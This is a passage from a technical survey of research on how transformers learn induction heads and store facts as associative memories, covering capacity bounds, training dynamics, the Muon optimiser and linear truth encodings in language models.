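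The circuit formed more slowly when sequences had fewer triggers or when the triggers were rare characters, apparently because $W_O^2$ then had fewer examples to learn from. It also formed more slowly when triggers changed between sequences, since $W_K^2$ has to store a link for every character that might be a trigger. Models trained with output characters drawn evenly from the alphabet still did well when the outputs at test time followed Shakespeare's statistics, but models trained on outputs that followed those statistics lost accuracy on unusual outputs.

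In larger language models, induction heads seem to appear abruptly. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the training samples that contributed most to them were spread evenly over training, not bunched around the time the heads appear. The heads kept developing when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in that window. These results fit a process in which gradients strengthen the links steadily but predictions improve only when all the parts work together. The study did not test Bietti's account directly.

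### Three gradient steps

Bietti and colleagues also proved that three gradient steps can produce the circuit. The first step trains $W_O^2$, the second $W_K^2$ and the third $W_K^1$, each starting from zero. After each step, the links the circuit needs are stronger than the others.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, characters drawn uniformly at random, and embeddings with so many dimensions that interference is negligible. It counts the loss only at the second occurrence of a single trigger. It also assumes the order of the steps, which comes from the experiments rather than the proof. It shows that the gradient contains enough information to find each matrix once the matrices after it are in place.

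The proof also exposes a weakness of the circuit. In $W_K^1$, the link from position $t$ to position $t-1$ has a strength of roughly

$$\frac{1}{t}\,\Pr(\text{the first trigger stands at position } t-1),$$

up to a constant. The factor $1/t$ alone makes the link at position 200 twenty times weaker than the one at position 10. First occurrences of a trigger are also rare late in a sequence, so the model gets little practice there. The experiments with frozen matrices showed the same pattern, with early positions learned much faster than late ones.

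Wang and Sato, at the University of Tokyo, examined this weakness in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024). They replaced absolute positions ("this is position 8") with relative ones ("this is one place back"). The first head then needs to link characters only to the label "one place back", and they proved that the strength of this link does not depend on position. After training on sequences of 256 characters, the model with relative positions had stored more than 90% of the desired links, while the model with absolute positions lacked most of those beyond position 128.

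They also trained both models on sequences of length 128 and tested them on length 256. Attention to the previous character is the average weight that the first head gives that character.

| | Accuracy, positions below 128 | Accuracy, positions below 256 | Attention to previous character, below 128 | Attention to previous character, below 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute positions | 82.8% | 79.3% | 0.55 | 0.20 |
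| Relative positions | 87.3% | 89.7% | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The failure at late positions thus comes from how *Birth of a Transformer* encodes position, not from induction heads themselves. With relative positions, however, the links in this design start from characters, so the head does not work for characters absent from training, whereas the version with absolute positions still does.

Wang and Sato then asked what happens when the context contradicts the model's global knowledge. For a hand-built model with strong links, they derived the score of a candidate $v$ after the token $q$:

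$$\text{score}(v)\approx\log\pi(v\mid q)+\tau\,\frac{f(v)}{\sum_{v'}f(v')} .$$

Here $\pi(v\mid q)$ is the stored probability, $f(v)$ counts how often "q v" occurs in the context, and $\tau$ is the strength of the induction head. If the stored probabilities of two candidates are 0.9 and 0.01, their logarithms differ by 4.5. When the context contains only the unlikely pair, the unlikely candidate becomes the more probable prediction if $\tau$ is larger than 4.5.

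In an experiment with capitals and countries, they gave a trained model prompts that paired a capital with two wrong partners in varying proportions. The model mostly chose the more frequent partner, as the formula predicts. It sometimes gave an answer from its global knowledge instead, especially when the two partners were equally frequent.

### Feed-forward layers and generic words

The matrix $W_F$ in *Birth of a Transformer* could store global pairs, but the researchers had built that division of labour into the model. In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) tested whether the same division arises in a two-layer transformer with ordinary feed-forward layers and trainable attention matrices. They made the task noisy by following the trigger with the correct character for that sequence half the time, and otherwise with a generic character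 that was the same in every sequence. In English, "the" plays a similar role after "to" or "in".

The trained model predicted the generic character about half the time, in line with its training data. When the researchers removed the second feed-forward layer, the model gave the correct character a probability of about 0.98. That layer had stored the link from the trigger to the generic character, and the second attention head attended only to correct characters. As in the earlier experiments, the model learned to predict the generic character before it learned the induction head.

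A theorem about a simplified one-layer model offers a reason. The feed-forward layer always receives the trigger, so its first gradient step gives the generic character a clear advantage. Attention at first averages over a context that varies from sequence to sequence, which makes the corresponding advantage $N$ times smaller, where $N$ is the vocabulary size. Learning the generic answer reliably through attention takes a number of examples proportional to $N$, while the feed-forward layer needs a number that grows only like $\log N$. Once the feed-forward layer has learned the generic answer, the next step on the attention matrix favours positions just after a trigger, and among these it favours the correct character. The preference for the correct character is only of order $N^{-4}$ after one step, and the proof assumes unlimited data.

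Chen and colleagues looked for the same division in trained language models. They used LASER, a method that Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues had published in 2023. It replaces a weight matrix with a low-rank approximation that keeps only the matrix's strongest directions. Applying LASER to feed-forward layers weakened generic predictions. After the prompt "Madrid is located in", Pythia-1B gave "the" a probability of 0.499 and "Spain" 0.079. After truncation, it gave "the" 0.027 and "Spain" 0.300.

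They also tested 100 sentences like "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The right name was 2.3 times as probable as "the" before truncation and 12.3 times after it. In checkpoints from Pythia's training, the model predicted "the" after about 10 steps but began to prefer the right name only after about 2,000.

The benefit for harder reasoning is limited. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. In the table, the number of examples is the number of worked solutions in the prompt.

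| Model | 1 example, full | 1 example, truncated | 8 examples, full | 8 examples, truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0% | 66.1% | 82.7% | 82.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7% | 46.1% | 56.0% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6% | 73.6% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

Truncation helped when the prompt contained one or two examples and hurt when it contained four or eight. Each model achieved its best score without truncation. A better prompt can have the same effect as truncation in the simple cases too. For example, Pythia completes "Madrid is located in the country of" with "Spain" without truncation.

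The split between the two kinds of layer also depends partly on a definition. Chen and colleagues count a prediction as a distributional association only if it depends on the last token alone. By this definition, recalling that Madrid is in Spain counts as reasoning from context, because the model has to combine "Madrid" with "located in". Other researchers have found such facts in the feed-forward layers.

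### When a shortcut replaces the circuit

A model can also solve a copying task without an induction head. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Bietti co-authored, studies sequences in which $\ell$ random tokens come before the first trigger and another $\ell$ come between its output and the second trigger. The answer is then always in the middle. If $\ell=3$, the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer is at position 5. A model can memorise "from position 9, copy position 5" and score perfectly in training, but it fails when the two gaps differ.

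Their one-layer model learns a mixture of the shortcut and the induction head in its first gradient steps. Each value of $\ell$ requires its own positional link, while the link from trigger to trigger is the same for all of them. Varying $\ell$ therefore divides the shortcut's strength among many links and leaves the induction head's strength intact. If $q_\ell$ is the probability of gap $\ell$ in the training data, the balance depends on the ratio

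$$\mathcal R=\frac{\max_\ell\,q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

If $\ell$ is always 3, $\mathcal R=1$; if the gaps are spread evenly from 3 to 8, $\mathcal R\approx0.27$. Kawata and colleagues proved that the model handles unequal gaps when $\mathcal R$ is below a threshold proportional to $1/M$, where $M$ is the number of possible triggers, and fails on some sequences when $\mathcal R$ is above another threshold of the same order. More possible triggers make the task harder because the model must learn a separate link for each one. This also helps explain why changing triggers slowed learning in *Birth of a Transformer*.

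Longer gaps lower $\mathcal R$ as well, but long sequences take more compute to process. The training distribution that meets $\mathcal R\le1/M$ with the least compute uses gaps from 1 to $M$, each with probability proportional to its length.

In experiments with gaps between 3 and 15, accuracy on unequal gaps generally rose as the range widened, and a larger set of triggers required a wider range. A three-layer transformer with ordinary joint training showed the same trend for gaps of up to 40, though the transition was less sharp. The theorem covers only part of the circuit, because the one-layer model receives the identity of the previous token as part of its input and so never has to learn the first of the two heads. The analysis also considers only absolute positions.

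Deeper models can also build the circuit in ways other than the three matrices described in *Birth of a Transformer*. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) trained three-layer transformers with one head per layer on a similar task, from 12 random starting points, and tracked three different induction circuits that competed during training.

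## How transformers store facts: the work at the Flatiron Institute

The proofs in *Birth of a Transformer* assumed embeddings with so many dimensions that stored links hardly interfered with each other, but a real language model has to fit many facts into matrices of limited size. At the Flatiron Institute, Bietti and his co-authors have studied how many links an associative memory can hold and how training stores them.

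### How many pairs fit in one matrix

Take $N$ inputs with random unit vectors $u_1,\dots,u_N$ in $d$ dimensions, and give each input its own answer with a random unit vector $v_i$. The simplest memory adds up the outer products with equal weight, $W=\sum_k v_ku_k^\top$. For input $i$, the score of answer $j$ is

$$v_j^\top Wu_i=\sum_k (v_j^\top v_k)(u_k^\top u_i).$$

The right answer, $j=i$, scores about 1, because the term $k=i$ equals 1. A wrong answer would ideally score 0, but it picks up noise. Two of its terms, $k=i$ and $k=j$, each contain one inner product of two different random vectors, which is typically about $1/\sqrt d$. The other terms contain two such inner products, so each is about $1/d$. The signs are random, so the squares add up, and the typical noise is

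$$\sqrt{\frac2d+\frac N{d^2}} .$$

With $d=128$ and 100 pairs, the noise is 0.15. The highest of the 99 wrong scores is usually around 0.4, and the matrix recalls the pairs reliably. With 5,000 pairs, the noise is 0.57, the highest wrong score is usually around 2, and the matrix recalls only a small fraction of the pairs.

When $N$ is large, the second term dominates. Doubling $d$ then allows four times as many pairs at the same noise level, so capacity grows roughly as $d^2$, which is also the number of entries in $W$. Growth is slightly slower than $d^2$ because more pairs also mean more wrong answers that may score high by chance. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved that this simple sum recalls every pair if $d^2$ exceeds $N$ by a logarithmic factor. Orthogonal embeddings would remove the noise, but only $d$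 vectors can be orthogonal in $d$ dimensions, so the same matrix would hold only 128 pairs.

An independent analysis has since found the exact limit for large $d$. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, studied the best possible matrix instead of the simple sum and derived the threshold

$$N\log N=\frac{d^2}{2}.$$

They proved it for a version of the problem in which each input has its own set of wrong answers, and Barnfield and colleagues proved it for the original version. For $d=128$ the formula gives about 1,160 pairs, although networks of the sizes tested stored somewhat more. In the simple sum, the scores of the right answers vary widely around their average, so some are too low. The best matrix raises each right answer's score to just above where the highest wrong score typically is.

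### Frequent and rare pairs

Some words and facts occur far more often than others. Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories*, assumed that the $x$-th most common input has a probability proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha>1$, a pattern known as Zipf's law. After $T$ training examples, the best storage scheme has an error rate of about

$$d^{-(\alpha-1)}+T^{-(1-1/\alpha)} .$$

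The first term is the probability that the matrix has no room to store an input, and the second is the probability that the input never occurred in training. If $\alpha=2$, the terms are $1/d$ and $1/\sqrt T$, so halving the first requires twice the dimension and halving the second requires four times the data.

This result gives a capacity of only about $d$ pairs, not $d^2$, because many inputs share a few answers. A wrong answer receives noise from every input that belongs to it, and each input contributes about $1/\sqrt d$ instead of $1/d$.

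The best scheme stores roughly the $d$ most frequent pairs with equal weight and leaves out the rest. A single gradient step on a very large batch instead weights each pair by its frequency. The links of rare pairs are then too weak to stand out from the noise of common ones, and the matrix recalls only about $d^{1/(2\alpha)}$ pairs. With $\alpha=2$ and $d=10{,}000$, that is about 10 pairs instead of 10,000, ignoring constant factors. In experiments, small batches and large steps came closer to equal weighting. Cabannes and colleagues found that Adam and layer normalisation, which rescales vectors to a standard length, also reduced the error with the big batches that large language models need for efficiency.

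Large steps can cause trouble when embeddings overlap. Cabannes, Şimşek and Bietti (2024), in *Learning Associative Memories with Gradient Descent*, worked this out for two inputs with probabilities $p_1>p_2$, whose embeddings have inner product $a$. Let $m_i$ be the margin of input $i$, the score of its right answer minus that of the wrong one. A gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the margin of the rare input by

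$$\Delta m_2=c\,\eta\left(\frac{p_2}{1+e^{m_2}}-\frac{a\,p_1}{1+e^{m_1}}\right),$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. The first term comes from learning the rare input, the second from learning the common one. With $p_1=0.75$, $p_2=0.25$ and $a=0.95$, the bracket starts at $-0.23$, so the first step pushes the rare input towards the wrong answer. If $\eta$ is large, the loss can jump sharply. As $m_1$ grows, however, the second term fades and the rare input catches up.

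In this example, both inputs eventually get the right answer at any step size, usually sooner with fairly large steps despite the jumps. Small transformers trained on an induction-head task behaved similarly. At large step sizes, their loss spiked more often but was much lower later in training.

The outcome can be worse when there are more inputs than dimensions. Even with three inputs in two dimensions, the matrix with the lowest cross-entropy loss can get the most frequent pair wrong, although another matrix would make fewer errors. The loss is convex, so these errors do not come from the optimiser getting stuck in a suboptimal local minimum.

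### Subjects, relations and answers

A fact such as "the capital of France is Paris" links an answer to a subject and a relation. Allen-Zhu and Li had observed that the number of such facts a language model can store grows almost in proportion to its number of parameters. To explain this, Nichani and colleagues designed a task in which a subject and a relation appear at random positions among meaningless tokens, and the model has to find both and produce the answer.

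With $S$ subjects and $R$ relations, there are $SR$ facts. The researchers proved that a one-layer transformer can answer every prompt correctly with about $SR$ feed-forward parameters, up to logarithmic factors, if it has enough attention heads to pick out the subject and relation. The attention matrices can store the facts instead, and they also need about $SR$ parameters if no relation has more possible answers than there are relations. Matching lower bounds show that both designs use close to the minimum number of parameters.

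The feed-forward layer can store more than $d^2$ pairs because its nonlinear function can raise the inner product of two embeddings to a power. For $d=128$, the inner product of two different embeddings is typically about 0.09. Cubing reduces this to about 0.0007, while the inner product of an embedding with itself remains 1. Interference therefore almost disappears, and a layer with $m$ hidden units can store about $md$ pairs.

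These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training a full transformer finds them. To study training, Nichani and colleagues analysed a simplified attention head and found that it learns in stages. It first learns which answers go with each relation, and only later which answer belongs to each subject. In between, when prompted for the capital of France, it spreads its prediction over capitals in general, which they call the "hallucination" stage. When there are more subjects than relations, each relation occurs more often in training than each subject, so the model learns the relations sooner.

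The task assumes that different relations never share an answer and that the prompt states the relation. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* drops the second assumption. Its prompts contain example pairs, such as France and Paris or Japan and Tokyo, and the model must infer the relation to answer for Italy. The facts are already stored in a feed-forward memory.

### Learning from limited data

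Theoretical studies of transformer training have often assumed unlimited data and orthogonal embeddings. Vural, Bietti and colleagues dropped both assumptions in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026). Their model receives a sequence of $L$ random tokens, one of which is marked. It has to learn to attend to the marked token and produce the corresponding answer from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens.

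They followed three gradient steps on $n$ examples. Success depends on the signal exceeding several kinds of noise. When the sequence is longer than the embedding dimension, one of the resulting conditions is

$$n\,d^2\gtrsim V L^{3/2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Doubling the dimension thus reduces the number of examples that this condition requires by a factor of four, while a sequence four times as long increases it by a factor of eight. For short sequences, a model can be as small as the capacity limit allows and still learn from little more than $V$ examples. Long sequences require either a larger model or more data.

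A lower bound shows that part of this trade-off applies to any method that uses only gradient information from the untrained network. The researchers saw similar scaling when they trained the transformer for longer, a case the theorem does not cover.

### The advantage of Muon

The optimiser also affects how well a matrix stores rare pairs. Muon, a recent alternative to Adam for training language models, changes the gradient of each weight matrix before using it to update the weights. Like any matrix, this gradient can be written as a sum of outer products of orthogonal directions, each multiplied by a number called a singular value. Muon keeps the directions and sets all the singular values to about 1.

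If the embeddings are orthogonal, the first gradient is roughly $\sum_i p_i\,v_iu_i^\top$, where $p_i$ is the frequency of pair $i$. Muon turns it into $\sum_i v_iu_i^\top$, which gives every pair equal weight. Earlier analyses of Muon on this problem assumed orthogonal embeddings, so they covered at most $d$ pairs. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (Kim, Nichani and colleagues, including Bietti, 2026) replaced this assumption with random Gaussian embeddings.

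They proved that when frequencies follow Zipf's law, one step of plain gradient descent recovers about the $d^{1/(2\alpha)}$ most frequent pairs, and one step of Muon recovers about $d^{1+1/(2\alpha)}$. Muon matches Newton's method, which uses second derivatives as well as gradients. The table applies these formulas to $d=1{,}000$ and $\alpha=1.5$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Steps | Pairs recalled, gradient descent | Pairs recalled, Muon |
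|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 46,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 130,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 260,000 |

From the fourth step on, gradient descent improves as Muon does, but three steps behind, and both approach the limit of about $d^2$, or one million pairs. Muon's advantage therefore comes early in training, and it requires large batches. In this example, the first step of gradient descent stops benefiting from larger batches at about 30 examples, while Muon continues to benefit up to about a million. The figures after the first step depend on a simplified version of the gradient.

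Two independent papers support the view that Muon helps with whatever training would otherwise learn late, though both assume orthogonal embeddings. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) finds that Muon learns rare pairs faster. In *Muon Learns Facts Better*, Li, Di and colleagues (2026) returned to the task with subjects and relations. Ordinary gradient descent takes about $\sqrt{S/R}$ times as long to learn the subjects as the relations. With 64 subjects and 16 relations, the factor was about 2, and an idealised version of Muon reduced it to nearly 1. All facts were equally common in this experiment, so Muon's benefit does not depend on some facts being rarer than others.

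Li and colleagues also cite work by Dragutinović and colleagues in which more balanced learning was harmful because it made a model less likely to discover structure shared between tasks.

### Facts in the embeddings

All these capacity results treat embeddings as fixed random vectors. The 2023 scaling-law paper had already shown that when training could adjust the embeddings, two dimensions were enough to assign 100 inputs to five answers without error, because training moved each input close to its answer.

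*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026), which Bietti co-authored, extended the idea to facts with several relations. It also allowed different relations to share answers, which Nichani and colleagues had ruled out. In the paper's construction, a subject's embedding consists of $R$ blocks, one for each relation, and each block contains a code for the answer. A person's embedding might have one block for birthplace and another for occupation. The feed-forward layer only has to select the block for the requested relation.

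For $N$ subjects, this requires an embedding dimension and a feed-forward width of about $R\log N$. Going from a thousand subjects to a million only doubles both. This contradicts the view that the attention and feed-forward matrices must grow in proportion to the number of facts. The facts still take up space, because they are now stored in the table of embeddings, which has a row for every subject. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of parameters is similar. Smaller matrices reduce computation, however, because a model multiplies by them for every token but looks up only the embedding rows it needs.

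To test whether trained models work this way, they froze a trained feed-forward layer and gave the model suitable embeddings for a new set of facts. The model answered correctly without retraining, which it could not have done if the layer had stored the old facts.

Questions that chain several relations, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?", are harder. If the model must answer a chain of $k$ relations directly, the known constructions need either a feed-forward width of about $NR$ or an embedding with about $R^k$ blocks, which is 1,000 blocks per subject for ten relations and a chain of three. A lower bound shows that requirements of this kind are unavoidable at the two extremes of embedding size, but it leaves a gap for intermediate sizes. If the model can write down each intermediate answer, one layer and a dimension of about $R\log N+k$ are enough.

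The evidence comes mostly from small models trained on artificial facts. In a large language model, a name often spans several tokens, so no single row of the embedding table represents it. The researchers suggest that the same structure might instead form in intermediate layers, but their experiments on pretrained models are only preliminary.

### Separating true statements from false ones

In many language models, a linear classifier can separate true statements from false ones using the model's internal vectors. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), by Ravfogel, Yehudai, Tal Linzen, Bruna and Bietti, proposes an explanation that builds on associative memory.

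The researchers start from the idea that false statements tend to occur together. In a collection of annotated news articles, 2.1% of the events mentioned with certainty were marked as false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. A model that recognises one false statement can therefore predict the next one better.

Their artificial data consist of sequences $x\,y\,x'\,y'$, with two subjects and their attributes, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo". With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. Let $g(x)$ be the correct attribute of subject $x$, and write $e$ for input embeddings and $w$ for output vectors. In a one-layer model with orthogonal embeddings and evenly spread attention, the trained value matrix $W$ has approximately this effect:

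$$We_x=-\alpha_1e_x+\beta_1w_{g(x)},\qquad We_y=\alpha_2e_{g^{-1}(y)}-\beta_2w_y ,$$

where all four coefficients are positive. The first equation retrieves the correct attribute of the subject and the second retrieves the subject to which the attribute belongs, each with a subtraction that matters for what follows.

Attention adds the two vectors. If $y=g(x)$, the terms cancel at least partly. With all four coefficients equal to 1, the sum is zero for a true statement and has length 2 for a false one. Layer normalisation then divides the model's whole internal vector by its length. This vector is shorter after a true statement, so the division leaves a stronger signal for $g(x')$ and the model predicts the second attribute more confidently. After "France Rome Japan", where the first statement is false, "Paris" scores as high as "Tokyo". The researchers proved that a linear classifier can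 separate true from false statements in this model, but only with layer normalisation.

When they trained all the parameters of a one-layer transformer with $\rho=0.99$, it memorised the attributes within about 1,000 batches. It kept predicting the correct attribute even after a false statement until about batch 7,500. Then the linear separation appeared, and the model became less confident after false statements. Small transformers with feed-forward layers went through the same two phases on simple English sentences about real facts.

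The researchers also tested Llama-3-8B, a pretrained model, on sentences about the languages people speak. A linear classifier separated true from false sentences with more than 95% accuracy in the middle and last layers. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable when the question followed two false sentences than when it followed two true ones. Shifting the model's internal vectors from the average for false sentences towards the average for true ones tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences.

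These tests show that Llama-3-8B is sensitive to false context and that the direction separating true from false affects its answers. They do not show that Llama-3-8B computes this direction by the cancellation in the toy model, and Ravfogel and colleagues think it unlikely that it uses exactly the same mechanism. In their theory, a statement counts as "true" if it gives the attribute that occurs most often with its subject in the training data, so a misconception that dominates the data would count as true.
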